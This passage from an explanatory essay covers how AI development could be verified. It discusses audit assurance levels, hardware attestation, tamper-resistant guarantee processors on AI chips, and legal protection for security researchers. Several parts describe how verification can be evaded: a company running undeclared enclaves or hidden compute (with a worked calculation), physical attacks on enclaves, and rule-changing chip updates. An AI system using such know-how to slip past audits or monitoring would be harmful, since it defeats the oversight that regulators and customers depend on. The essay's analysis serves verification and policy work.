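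Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, alongside destructive tests on sample chips to look for tampering. Phones already check attestations before they send a message to WhatsApp's enclaves, but an AAL-4 audit has to account for all of a company's relevant systems, including any it tries to hide, which a phone can't do. Auditors at lower levels could still use attestations where they exist. For example, AAL-2 auditors are supposed to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. The paper suggests comparing statistical "signatures" of the two models, but an attested hash of the weights would be more conclusive.

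In January 2026 the paper estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. It marked both estimates as uncertain. AAL-3 auditors could not be paid by the company they audit, and there is no established alternative source of funding. The paper suggests that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing contracts. That would let a defence ministry or a public hospital system demand audits without a new law.

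### Building verification into AI chips

Some people would rather change the chips than rely on auditors. In a 2025 essay for IFP, a US think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple say they want AI chips to provide evidence about models, much as odometers provide evidence about used cars. Before odometers, buyers were reluctant to buy used cars because they couldn't tell how worn they were.

In this design, each AI chip gets a second processor, the guarantee processor, on the path data takes in and out of the chip. It can encrypt and sign that data, and check claims about how people use the chip. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secrets and stops working. This is meant to stop physical attacks like TEE.fail.

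According to Ammann and Dalrymple, such a chip could prove that a model passed a safety test, show roughly where the chip is, or measure how much computing went into training a model. It could also help prevent theft of the weights, because the model could be made to run only on protected chips.

They doubt that companies will build this on their own, because no single company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives, and security that benefits everyone tends to be underfunded. They propose a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a working prototype with an open design. Chip makers would then develop it further. Putting the design into commercial chips would cost far more.

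Gloria Z's review was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that doesn't necessarily share its conclusions. Gloria Z is more optimistic about the market, arguing that private AI products already give companies a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems, and that governments could build on those products. But companies gain little from defending against an attacker as powerful as a state. The last two years fit both views fairly well. Several companies have launched enclave-based services, while Intel and AMD still don't promise protection against someone with a cheap interposer.

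Better chips also wouldn't reveal computing that nobody declares. A machine can run an approved enclave next to a second one that the auditor never hears about. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, whose owner hides 1% of the capacity. Under a treaty proposed by MIRI researchers, the strictest limit on training a model would be 10^24 operations. The hidden share would reach it in

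`10^24 / (0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days`

The same gap affects claims about theft and privacy, since a hidden enclave could also hold a second copy of the weights or of the hospital's prompts. Inspectors could look for undeclared work by measuring electricity use and network traffic. They could also pick a GPU at random and have it compute something with the weights it is supposed to hold. A slow answer would suggest that it holds something else. Gloria Z says nobody has yet settled on a complete design for this.

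### Surveillance and control

Another objection is that governments could use verification to watch everyone's conversations. Gloria Z calls mass surveillance in the name of safety one of the worst ways AI governance could fail, but thinks enclaves can help prevent it. The law could require every request to pass through a safety filter inside an enclave that records only that the filter ran. An auditor could use attestations to confirm that the filter was in place, without reading anyone's prompts. Citizens could use the same attestations to check that a government hadn't added a program to collect their prompts.

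This reply is convincing only if someone outside the government can read the filter's code and object when it changes. A filter first used to detect weapons could later be changed to detect political speech, and the new measurement alone wouldn't reveal this.

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that attestation would let companies dictate which programs people run on their own computers. A bank could, for instance, turn away customers who used a browser it hadn't approved. Schoen proposed an "owner override" that would let owners make the chip report whatever they chose. This makes sense for a home computer, but the owner of an AI server is often the company that the hospital wants to check. An override would then make attestation useless, because the company could choose what the chip reports.

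This concern is greater with Ammann and Dalrymple's chips, because they could enforce rules as well as report facts. For example, they could block anyone without a licence from training a large model, and an update could change the rules after the chips were sold. Whoever approves the updates would have great power over the chips' owners. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 against building kill switches or backdoors into chips because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

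Ammann and Dalrymple address some of this by insisting on an open design that independent experts can search for backdoors, and on checks that run inside the chip so that no sensitive data has to leave it. An open design doesn't settle who may change the rules, though. Chip makers could require several organisations in different countries to sign each update and record it in a public log. They could also leave out enforcement, since a hospital that wants to know what happens to its prompts needs the chip to report accurately but doesn't need it to be able to refuse to work.

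### Testing without permission

Researchers sometimes obtain evidence without a company's agreement, and their legal risk depends largely on whose computer they test. The TEE.fail team attacked servers it controlled, and Moore's team sent its own fake secrets through ordinary customer accounts. Both faced much less legal risk than someone who breaks into a provider's live system, even if only to warn the provider's customers.

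In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and companies can also sue under it. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own laws, and a later administration could withdraw it. Copyright law also restricts breaking the digital locks on software. An exemption allows good-faith security research on devices that researchers acquired lawfully, which helps with a processor bought in a shop but not with a cloud provider's server.

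These laws also limit reviews like teemoon's. Without NEAR AI's permission, the volunteers might have broken the law just by trying to reach its unprotected administrative functions from outside.

A bug bounty gives researchers permission in advance to test the systems it covers. But the company writes the rules and can leave out the servers it least wants anyone to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that lawmakers and developers create "safe harbors", legal protection for good-faith research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established good practice to qualify, and the protection would be narrow enough that people could still be held liable for harm they cause.

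The safe harbour's conditions need careful wording. If researchers had to notify the company before every test, a dishonest company could clean up its servers first, and a campaign like Moore's would find very little. If there were almost no conditions, a thief caught with a hospital's prompts could claim to be a researcher. A reasonable rule might allow researchers to run unannounced tests using only their own accounts and data, and require them to tell the company quickly if they find someone else's data. But the company could still close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of service, unless the safe harbour also covered contracts.
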